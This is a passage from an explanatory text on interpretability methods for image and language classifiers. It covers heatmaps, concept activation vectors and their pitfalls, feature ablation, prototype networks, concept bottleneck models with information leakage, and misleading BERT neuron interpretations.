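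Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU to show only what supports the class, because negative regions often belong to other objects in the picture. Without it, their heatmaps located objects less accurately. They tested how well the heatmaps locate objects on the image classifier VGG-16 by drawing a box around the largest bright region. The error rate for the top prediction was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for an earlier method that used pixel gradients. Zhou and colleagues' method had an error rate of 57.2%, and it required a modified network that misclassified about 3% more images.

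A heatmap can be useful for finding an object without showing what the network relied on. If a network recognised boats by the surrounding water, a faithful heatmap would mark the water and do badly on a test of locating the boat. Other researchers have since run randomisation tests, which check whether heatmaps change when the network's weights do.

### Passing the score backwards

Concept relevance propagation keeps the features separate. Achtibat and colleagues built it on an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the logit as the total amount of "relevance" and hands it back from layer to layer. If neuron *i* has activation *a<sub>i</sub>* and feeds into neuron *j* with weight *w<sub>ij</sub>*, it supplies *z<sub>ij</sub>* = *a<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ij</sub>* of the total that *j* receives. It gets back the same proportion of *j*'s relevance *R<sub>j</sub>*:

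*R*<sub>*i*←*j*</sub> = (*z<sub>ij</sub>* / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *z<sub>ij</sub>*) × *R<sub>j</sub>*

A neuron's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the neurons it feeds into. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

Achtibat and colleagues add a mask that isolates one feature by setting the relevance of all the other features in its layer to zero, so that only the chosen feature's relevance is passed on. In the zebra example, stripes receive 2.4 of the 4.2 units of relevance. Suppose the stripes activation of 2.0 is made up of 1.5 from a feature for dark bars and 0.5 from a feature for pale gaps. The dark bars then receive 2.4 × 1.5/2.0 = 1.8 and the pale gaps receive 0.6. When the relevance reaches the pixels, it forms a heatmap for stripes alone, whose values still add up to 2.4.

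Conservation makes the relevance scores easy to read but doesn't guarantee that they are correct. In a network with ReLU neurons and no biases, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times activation. The rule also divides by the sum of a neuron's inputs, so the scores can become very large when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If two inputs supply 5.1 and −5.0 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, they receive scores of 51 and −50. Researchers therefore use modified rules, and the choice of rule affects the result.

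An example from Achtibat and colleagues shows why activation is a poor measure of contribution. Four feature maps in a version of VGG-16 responded to buttons or keys, and all four were active on photographs of remote controls. For the answer "remote control", the two maps for round buttons had positive relevance, a map for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For "laptop computer", the keyboard map had positive relevance and the round-button maps had negative relevance. The fourth map was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". A list of active features would include all four as evidence of buttons, but would not show how the network distinguished remote controls from laptops.

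The method can also select example images for a feature by how relevant the feature was to a given answer, rather than by how strongly the images activate it. One feature map was most active on white strokes. The images selected for it by relevance included watermarks, which helped the network recognise several unrelated classes, but also a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

### Testing with concept vectors

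Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) starts with a concept that a person chooses and examines a whole class of inputs, whereas the methods described so far start with a feature and measure its contribution to one output. To test whether stripes matter to "zebra", Kim and colleagues collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, and record a layer's activations for both. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations for the striped pictures.

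For each zebra photograph *x*, they calculate the sensitivity of the zebra logit to a small step in this direction:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of activations, *h* is the rest of the network up to the zebra logit, and ∇*h* is the gradient. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random pictures each time. A meaningful concept should give similar scores across the runs. They discard a concept if a two-sided *t*-test doesn't show that its average score differs from 0.5, the score they would expect from a meaningless concept. A later study of diabetic eye disease, *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024),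 used 20 sets of negative examples.

Suppose the concept vectors in the zebra example match the features perfectly. The sensitivity is then 1.2 for stripes and 0.6 for grass, and because the layer is linear, these values are the same for every photograph. Both are positive, so stripes and grass each get a TCAV score of 1, even if none of the zebra photographs contain grass. Repeating the test would not distinguish them, since both would score 1 in every run.

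TCAV therefore measures how consistently a concept would push the logit upwards, but not how far, or whether the concept contributed to any of the outputs. Kim and colleagues mention that one could instead take the size of the sensitivity into account.

In GoogLeNet and Inception V3, the method gave several expected results, such as high scores for red in fire engines and for stripes in zebras. Some scores suggested biases, such as a high score for "female" in the class "apron". For the class "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept were enough to rank arms above the other concepts, which fits an earlier finding that a synthesized picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it. The significance test removed some vectors for "dotted" that had high scores for "zebra" in one layer of GoogLeNet.

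Agreement with expectations is weak evidence, so Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they could estimate what the network used. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to estimate how much it relied on the picture. All the networks still recognised cabs well, and the TCAV score was higher for the picture than for the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. This was an easy case, however, because the networks had only two main cues, and a photograph is very different from a printed word.

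Kim and colleagues then examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, the concepts doctors use to diagnose it had high scores, and an irrelevant concept had a low one. For level 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 also had a fairly high score. The network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, and its sensitivity to these aneurysms may be one cause. A doctor said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight. Nobody removed them from the images to check whether the grades would change.

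### How concept vectors mislead

The first difficulty is statistical. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a concept with no real influence has a sensitivity close to zero, so a tiny error in the vector can flip the sensitivity's sign. More example pictures make the vector more accurate but may not make the score more stable, because the sign of a number so close to zero is still random. In a linear last layer, every photograph has the same gradient, so all the signs would flip together and the score for an irrelevant concept could jump from 0 to 1 between runs.

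Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, Φ(*αS*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *α* controls the steepness. With *α* = 1, stripes would score 0.88 and grass 0.73 in the zebra example, and a concept with no influence would score 0.5. One of their recommended settings for *α* turns the score into the probability that the concept's influence is positive. This probability is a sensible measure of confidence, but it doesn't measure the size of the influence, because with enough examples it would approach 1 for both stripes and grass.

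A more serious problem is that the vector may not represent the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained standard linear classifiers to detect 148 concepts from the activations of ResNet-50. For "horse", they then trained a second classifier to detect pictures that the first had wrongly labelled as horses. None of the pictures used to train the second classifier contained a horse. Across all 148 concepts, the second classifiers detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard ones.

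The two kinds of vector also had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same rooms. Much of what a standard "horse" vector detects may therefore be fields, fences and other animals. Researchers often report a classifier's accuracy as evidence that its vector represents the right concept, but this experiment shows that the accuracy could come largely from things that accompany the concept.

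In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show how correlations between concepts can affect TCAV scores. They made artificial images of coloured and textured shapes and trained a network to detect striped triangles. In one version of the data, only triangles could be red. "Red" then got a high TCAV score, along with "striped" and "triangle". But the network detected all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, whatever their colour, so it probably did not need red. "Red" scored highly because its vector pointed partly in the direction for triangles.

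They also found that the answer can depend on the layer. In another network trained on the artificial images, the score for "cross" suggested a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although both layers clearly represented the shape. Testing a single layer would not reveal such complete disagreement, but it was rare, occurring in 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class in the artificial data and 2.1% of those they tested in ResNet-50.

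Nicolson and colleagues then tried to explain a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Irregular features that dermatologists associate with melanoma had high scores for the malignant class. But with random pictures as negative examples, the classifiers behind the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Using pictures that lacked the feature raised this to 60–75%, but the vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then often resembled each other more than they resembled any other concept. The researchers concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores for the medical concepts. The scores were therefore not evidence that the network agreed with medical knowledge, even though the scores themselves did.

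Correlations in the test images can also produce high importance scores for a feature the network never saw in training. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without microscope lens outlines, then added an outline to some of the test images, mostly those of melanoma. The network could not have learned to rely on the lens. Yet a linear classifier's importance score for the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total as the lens became more strongly associated with melanoma, and the scores from two concept-vector methods also stayed high.

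Their own method, ICON, considers all the concepts together, dividing the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts and the correct answer and reporting the amount left unexplained. For the network trained without the lens, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. It detected the lens in the early layers, which is correct because the lens was visible in the images and the network only filtered it out later. Rane and colleagues also trained ten networks on data in which the proportion of melanoma images with a lens ranged from 0% to 90%. As that proportion increased, the lens's share of the variation at the final logit rose from about 0% to 43%.

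Tracing a concept through to the logit is a good way to tell whether the network uses it or merely represents it. But when two concepts explain the same variation, ICON assigns the shared part to the stronger one. If a network used both, the weaker concept would get too little credit.

### Removing a feature

Ablation tests directly whether the output depends on a feature by removing the feature and running the rest of the network. This seems to avoid these problems, but activations have no natural "off" value, so the researcher has to choose a replacement, and different choices can give different results.

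Suppose half the training photographs show zebras, with a stripes activation of 2, and half show horses, with an activation of 0. Replacing the activation with zero changes the network's answer to "horse", as before. Replacing it with the average, 1, gives logits of 3.0 for "zebra" and 1.4 for "horse", so the answer is still "zebra". Using zero tests what the network would do if there were no stripes, while using the average comes closer to removing information about whether there are stripes. Both replacements are common. Oikarinen and Weng used zero, and Arora and colleagues used averages.

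In this example, the average is also a value that no training photograph produces. The later layers were trained on activations from real images, and training did not determine how they should respond to others. Even a value that occurs in training can create a combination of activations that does not. If we removed a feature for edges and left the stripes feature active, the later layers would receive stripes without edges, which no photograph contains. The output might change because the network relied on the edges feature, or because the later layers were not trained on this combination.

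Ablation can also miss features that substitute for each other. In the example with the mane, removing either the stripes or the mane leaves the score at 1, so each seems unnecessary, but removing both reduces the score to 0. With *n* features there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible groups to remove, which is too many to test in a real network.

Achtibat and colleagues found a similar result with a photograph of a safe that had a watermark across it. They used their method to identify the 20 feature maps most relevant to the watermark, then set these to zero one after another. The network's confidence changed, but the watermark was not decisive, and they concluded that other features were enough to recognise the safe. This is consistent with the relevance scores, because the watermark could have contributed to the logit even though the network would have given the same answer without it.

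### Eight features in an aircraft classifier

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) ablated features as well as the matching parts of the image. The network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, classifies aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Its last convolutional stage produces a 7 × 7 grid with 768 activations at each position. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents on these activations, and it explained 99.8% of their variance.

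Sharma then picked eight latents that seemed to respond to recognisable things, such as passenger windows, landing gear or the struts between a biplane's wings. None responded to only one thing. One, for example, responded mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s but sometimes to the engine. For each latent, Sharma used the 50 patches from the test images that activated it most.

In the first experiment, Sharma blurred the patch, or a 3 × 3 block of patches around it, and compared the effect with that of blurring a random part of the same image. Blurring avoided the sharp edges that painting the area a single colour would have added. In the second experiment, Sharma left the image unchanged and set the latent to zero, either at its most active position or across the whole grid, and compared the effect with that of removing a random latent. To exclude the SAE's reconstruction error,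 Sharma measured these effects against a run in which the SAE rebuilt the activations with nothing removed. The table gives averages over the eight latents.

| Intervention | Drop in the correct logit | Drop with random control | Answers changed | Answers changed with random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur a 3 × 3 block | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
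| Remove the latent at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Remove the latent everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

The latents were clearly active on parts of the image that mattered. But blurring the larger block reduced the logit about 46 times as much as removing the latent everywhere. Even removing the most influential of the eight, which responded to the wings and engines of Boeing 747s, reduced the logit by only 0.237. It would be wrong to say that the network recognised a 747 because this latent was active, although the patches where it was active may well have been important.

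Part of the gap arises because the network averages activations over all 49 positions before classifying the aircraft, so a change at one position has little effect on the result. Removing a latent everywhere had about 14 times the effect of removing it only at its most active position, which suggests that most of its contribution came from elsewhere in the image. Blurring a block also changes many latents at once, because it removes everything visible there, including edges, markings and the shape of the fuselage.

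The random controls are fairly easy to beat. A random latent is often already zero, in which case removing it changes nothing. A latent that was active on the same aircraft would make a stricter comparison. A random patch may fall on the sky, where blurring does little harm. The results cover only strong activations of eight latents that Sharma chose by hand, and provide little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

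Sharma attributes this to the evidence for each aircraft being spread over several latents and positions. That is plausible, particularly as SAEs tend to split one feature into several latents, but removing latents one at a time cannot show whether the evidence is spread out or these eight latents matter little. Sharma suggests removing groups of related latents together. If the logit then fell by much more than the sum of the separate drops, the latents in the group had been compensating for each other when only one was removed.

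## Networks built to decide through readable features

In Sharma's aircraft experiment, eight latents contributed little to the network's answers, even though they seemed to show what it had recognised. Any post-hoc explanation can mislead in this way, because it plays no part in the computation. Some researchers therefore build networks that can reach an answer only through features people can read. Cynthia Rudin, who helped to design one of these networks, has argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models rather than on explanations of opaque ones.

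### Classifying by resemblance

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. Its convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid with a vector at each position. The network also stores ten vectors of the same length for each class, called prototypes. Its similarity score for prototype *p<sub>j</sub>* is

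*g<sub>j</sub>* = max<sub>*z*</sub> log[(‖*z* − *p<sub>j</sub>*‖² + 1) / (‖*z* − *p<sub>j</sub>*‖² + *ε*)]

where *z* runs over the vectors in the grid and *ε* is a small constant that keeps the score finite. With *ε* = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. Only the best match in the photograph counts.

The logit for a class is a weighted sum of the scores, Σ *w<sub>j</sub>g<sub>j</sub>*. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against one of that species' prototypes and the wing scored 4.392 against another. If both weights are 1, these two matches add about 10.9 to the woodpecker logit.

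Training has three stages. The convolutional layers and the prototypes first learn together, with a loss that is lower when each photograph has a patch close to a prototype of its own class and no patch close to prototypes of other classes. At this point the prototypes are arbitrary vectors that correspond to no picture. The training program then projects each prototype onto a real patch by replacing *p<sub>j</sub>* with the closest grid vector from any training photograph of its class. Finally, it adjusts the weights and pushes those between a prototype and other classes towards zero, so that the network rarely relies on reasoning such as "this is not a cardinal, so it is more likely to be a woodpecker".

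Projection sets each prototype equal to the vector of a training patch, so there is no doubt about which example the network used. The link between a prototype and its picture is therefore more definite than the link between a unit and its top-activating images.

On cropped photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network it was based on in two of six cases and less accurate in the other four. The largest drop was from 81.5% to 78.0%. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to read.

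The weak point is the claim that one patch looks like another. The score measures distance between vectors that the convolutional layers produce, and training shapes those vectors to separate species without using human judgments of which patches look alike. Two red heads may be close because of their colour, shape or feather texture, and the pair of pictures does not show which. A later paper, *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (2020), is about explaining the prototypes themselves. A grid vector can also carry information from well outside the displayed patch, since each convolutional layer mixes in neighbouring positions.

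Chen and colleagues show examples of prototypes whose closest matches make sense to a person, such as one whose matches are all heads of black-footed albatrosses. Other prototypes had closest matches from several species. These were usually patches of background, which the method can remove automatically. But the method would miss a background that appears with only one species, because its closest matches would all come from the right class.

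### Passing every answer through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model uses words where ProtoPNet uses pictures. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe its prediction as

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The first stage, *g*, turns the image *x* into a list of scores for concepts that people chose in advance. The second stage, *f*, computes the answer from these scores alone. The zebra example would be a concept bottleneck if training had made its three features match the concepts "stripes", "horse-shaped body" and "grass".

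Every training image needs concept labels as well as the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. Independent training teaches *f* on the true concept labels, although it will later receive the scores that *g* predicts. Sequential training fits *g* first and then teaches *f* on its predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

task loss + *λ* × concept loss

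where a small *λ* favours accurate answers over accurate concepts.

They tested these networks on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. The X-ray network used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird network used 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, to choose among 200 species. The table compares these networks with a standard network trained without concepts. The X-ray results are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average distance from the radiologists' grades.

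| Training | Knee X-rays: error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on X-rays, and the sequential network needed about a quarter of the data to match the standard one. On birds, the bottleneck raised the error rate by 2 to 7 percentage points. Concepts were also harder to read from the standard bird network, where linear classifiers got 9% of them wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck networks.

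The design also lets a person correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can change that score, and *f* recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. On X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, independent training benefited most, presumably because *f* had learned from true labels.

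These simulations assume that people make no mistakes, so Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic. In one case, when they trained the X-ray network jointly with *λ* = 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. This should not happen if the network uses each concept to mean what its name says.

### How "winged" can tell a bird from a bat

The likely culprit is leakage, which means that information passes through the bottleneck that the concept names do not describe. Suppose a network has to tell birds from bats and its only concept is "winged". It gives a photograph of a bat a score of 0.71 and a photograph of a bird 0.79. Anyone reading the concept layer sees "winged" in both cases, which is correct. But the second stage computes the logit for "bird" as

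100 × (score − 0.75)

This is −4 for the bat and +4 for the bird, which correspond to probabilities of 2% and 98%. Both answers are correct, but "it has wings" doesn't explain either one.

Now suppose a person confirms that the bat has wings and sets the wings score to 1. The logit rises to 25, and the network, which had classified the bat correctly, now assigns a probability of almost 1 to its being a bird.

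Joint training can favour this arrangement. If both photographs scored 1 for "winged", the concept loss would be zero, but the network could do no better than give bird and bat a probability of 0.5 each, for a task loss of ln 2, or 0.69. With scores of 0.71 and 0.79, the average concept loss is 0.29 and the task loss is 0.02. Even with *λ* = 1, the total falls from 0.69 to 0.31.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer *y* that the scores *ĉ* add to the yes-or-no concepts *c*:

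leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

Here *H* is the remaining uncertainty. With equal numbers of birds and bats, knowing that an animal is winged leaves one bit of uncertainty and knowing the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. Measuring accuracy would not reveal this leakage, because the concept and the answer are both right every time.

### Catching the leak

One way to detect leakage is to test whether a network still does well when given too few concepts for its task. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee X-ray networks with a single concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of that concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained networks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, compared with 0.42 for a joint network with all ten concepts. A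 single number labelled as one clinical finding therefore carried almost as much information about the grade as ten did.

Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that joint training caused the leakage and recommended training the two stages independently. But the first stage can leak information even when it is trained without the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a dataset that contained neither digit. They then froze this network and trained a second one to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every image, so the accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

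Their explanation is that a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 might lie closer to that boundary than a 0 does, so the scores preserve some of the layout of the data, which the second network can use. The same can happen with any continuous score.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) turns the idea into a general measure. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, then predicts the answer from the weakest concept alone, the weakest two, and so on. If the network's scores predict the answer better than the true values do, they contain information that the true values don't.

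### Remedies and their price

The obvious remedy is to pass only yes-or-no values to the second stage, which researchers call a hard bottleneck. The bat and the bird would both become 1, and the difference between 0.71 and 0.79 would be lost. (In practice, such networks often draw many sets of yes-or-no values according to the probabilities and average the resulting answers.)

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares hard bottlenecks with soft ones, which pass on the scores themselves. The table shows the results for birds.

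| Bottleneck | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, *λ* = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, *λ* = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, *λ* = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

A single mistake among the 112 concepts counts as a failure, so the 0.1% looks worse than it is. A network that got each concept right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would score only about 3%. Still, the soft networks with small *λ* identified the species well but usually got at least one concept wrong, and their accuracy fell quickly when the researchers corrected concepts.

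The hard bottleneck was about 3 points less accurate than the best soft one. Havasi and colleagues attributed part of this gap to the bottleneck predicting each concept separately. When an image could show either fur or scales, the network may then assign some probability to the animal having both. Their autoregressive version predicts the concepts one after another, basing each prediction on the earlier ones. It closed most of the gap but took about five times as long to train.

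*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reduces that burden by letting one correction update other concepts too. The network sorts each image, without labels, into classes that share a typical combination of concepts. Suppose it gives equal weight to a class of mostly black birds and a class of mostly brown ones, and that a black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second. The probability of a black throat is then 0.5. If a person confirms that the crown is black, the weights shift to 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

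In Park's tests on birds, this network identified the species correctly 72.4% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a soft bottleneck and 67.3% for a plain hard one. After five corrections it reached 96.9%, while the plain hard bottleneck reached 76.8%. Park also simulated people who answered wrongly 20% of the time. These errors lowered accuracy, averaged over all numbers of corrections, from 99% to 82%, or to 94% if the network allowed for mistakes. The near-perfect accuracy reported after correction in this literature therefore depends on people making almost no mistakes.

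Hard (yes-or-no) concepts may not stop leakage completely. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, captured more about the digits than expected. A long list of yes-or-no values can identify an image, whatever the values are called.

### Is some leakage worth having?

All these remedies assume that the concepts are sufficient for the task, which is rarely true outside a few well-labelled datasets. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, designers must choose between leakage and poor accuracy. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a network without leakage identified 47.6% of species, while one with 500 additional unnamed activations identified 73.3%.

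Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concept list leaves out and each concept keeps its own place in the bottleneck, so that correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. To encourage this, training also penalises the errors the network makes when all its named concepts are set to their true values. With this training, corrections worked well despite the 500 extra activations.

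The leaky network also relied on mostly the same named concepts as the network without leakage. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two networks. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two networks without leakage that differed only in their random start (4.5). Without the extra penalty, only 2.0 matched.

This is good evidence that corrections can be useful despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the explanation is adequate, because 500 small weights can together contribute more to a logit than five large ones. The 26-point difference in accuracy comes from information that the 22 names do not cover, so for many photographs an accurate explanation would have to mention unnamed information. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that a network limited to an incomplete list cannot explain any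 more and is less accurate.

Whether that trade is acceptable seems to me to depend on whether the user can see how large the "something else" is. To show how large it is, Havasi and colleagues estimate what fraction of the network's information about the answer the named concepts contain. A score of 1 means they contain all of it. Their network also adds unnamed concepts, but in a separate channel that the user can switch off.

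### Bottlenecks without concept labels

Labelling every training image with 112 concepts takes a lot of work, and most tasks lack such labels. The label-free bottleneck, which Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the labelling. In Park's description, a language model generates a list of concepts, and the concept layer learns to match CLIP's estimates of how well each concept fits each image. A linear layer with few nonzero weights then computes the answer.

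The concepts are only as reliable as CLIP, and correcting them can lower accuracy. In Park's experiments on a dataset with ten classes of everyday objects and animals, the accuracy of a label-free bottleneck fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after Park supplied the "true" values of 50 of the 143 concepts, while the accuracy of Park's own network rose from 87.7% to 89.9%. The comparison is a little unfair to the label-free network because its concepts are continuous activations with no natural "yes" value to insert. The "true" values came from CLIP rather than from people.

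Other methods find the features before naming them. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents the Language-aligned Concept Foundation Model (CFM), which finds features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and uses them for several tasks. The model smooths CLIP's vectors for the patches of an image so that patches showing similar things get similar vectors. A Matryoshka SAE then describes each patch using about 12 of its 8,192 latents. Because the SAE encodes each patch separately, the model can show where in the image each latent is active.

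The method names a latent with the word or phrase whose CLIP vector is closest to it in direction. This works poorly for specific latents, because in a Matryoshka SAE they may encode only what the general ones leave out. The direction for "leatherback turtle", for example, might contain whatever distinguishes it from other turtles, but not "turtle". The researchers therefore find the latents that are nearly always active on the patches where a more specific one is active, treat these as its parents, and add their directions to its own before searching for a name.

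The SAEs in earlier sections stood beside the network they described. Here the later steps receive only the latents, or the patch vectors rebuilt from them, so anything the SAE misses is unavailable to the answer. Wittenmayer and colleagues found that this cost little:

| Task | CFM | Comparable model without readable features |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying objects (ImageNet) | 78.9% | 80.2% |
| Classifying places (Places365) | 55.4% | 55.1% |
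| Outlining objects and regions, average IoU on eight benchmarks | 41.3% | 41.4% |

An earlier bottleneck that also named SAE latents scored slightly higher on ImageNet, at 79.5%, but it could not show where its concepts were in the image. For captions, the researchers fed the latents to a small language model and report that they performed about as well as the original CLIP features. Removing the "cake" latent also deleted the cake from a caption while keeping the drink next to it.

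In their user study, five people rated each of about 1,000 latents after seeing its top-activating images with the active regions marked. The raters found more than half of the latents mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of the ratings were at least "somewhat consistent". The study is large for the field, but it covers only strong activations. The test of CFM's names was easier because it compared them only with names drawn at random from CFM's list. CFM's names were closer to the labels that people wrote themselves. Wittenmayer and colleagues say that the naming has room for improvement.

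CFM's explanations are also more complete for some tasks than for others. In classification and segmentation, the output is a weighted sum of the latents, so each latent's contribution can be calculated exactly. In captioning, the latents go into a language model with billions of parameters, and how that model processes them is still opaque.

### Opaque layers under a readable one

Jonas Fischer, who leads the group that developed CFM, says in idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026) that people need to know what a decision is based on to check whether it is right for the right reasons. A readable layer allows part of that check. If a network rounds its concepts to yes or no, two images with the same concepts must get the same answer, and anyone can work out how the answer would change if a concept were different. No post-hoc method guarantees this. But the guarantee doesn't cover how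 the millions of weights below the concept layer produced a concept such as "striped wing".

Margeloiu and colleagues examined those lower layers with heatmaps. The heatmaps for the concept "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" did not isolate the leg. Independent training, which the researchers had recommended as a guard against leakage, did not change these results. They add that heatmap methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, so this evidence is only suggestive.

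Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. A network could therefore recognise the species first, from any cue, and then produce that species' list of concepts. The concepts would be accurate and corrections would work, but the explanation would be backwards, because the "striped wing" score would be high only because the lower layers had already identified the bird. The score could be high even for a photograph in which the wing is hidden.

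Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, then swapped the backgrounds between species for the test. The standard network got 62.7% of species wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. The bottleneck did better, probably because several species share each concept, so no concept goes with just one background. But its error was still far above the 19.9% on the original photographs, and the share of wrong concepts rose from 3.1% to 6.9%. The concept scores seem to have depended partly on the background, even though every concept name referred to a part of the bird.

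## Why these explanations work best for images

Many of the clearest intermediate features that researchers have found, such as detectors for curves and dog heads, come from image classifiers. One reason is that people can look at a visual feature in the same form as the input, and they often recognise it at a glance. Vision networks also preserve information about position, so a method can show where in the input a feature is. Pixels vary continuously, so a program can synthesize a picture of a feature by adjusting them in small steps. Large image collections already have labels for objects, parts and textures, and viewers are usually familiar with the concepts in the pictures.

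All five claims are partly true, but other kinds of data share some of these advantages, and some images lack them.

### One BERT neuron, three meanings

A viewer can take in nine photographs of striped things almost at once. The equivalent for text is a list of passages that strongly activate a feature. Like the photographs, the passages are in the same form as the network's input, but someone has to read them one by one. A few sentences can also share a topic, a grammatical pattern, a length or a style of punctuation, so it can be hard to tell which of these activates the feature.

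*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading it can be to interpret a neuron from the sentences that most activate it. BERT, an early language model from Google, turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what a song meant. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who had used only one collection would have had little reason to doubt the clear meaning it suggested.

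To find out how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four collections, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. Patterns were about as common for random directions as for neurons, appearing in 82% of sets.

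Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why a direction in BERT can seem to stand for something it doesn't. First, the collections of sentences differ so much that a simple classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which collection it came from. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and have something in common, even if the direction doesn't stand for it. Third, people are good at seeing patterns, though one annotator reported about 0.6 patterns per set and another 1.6.

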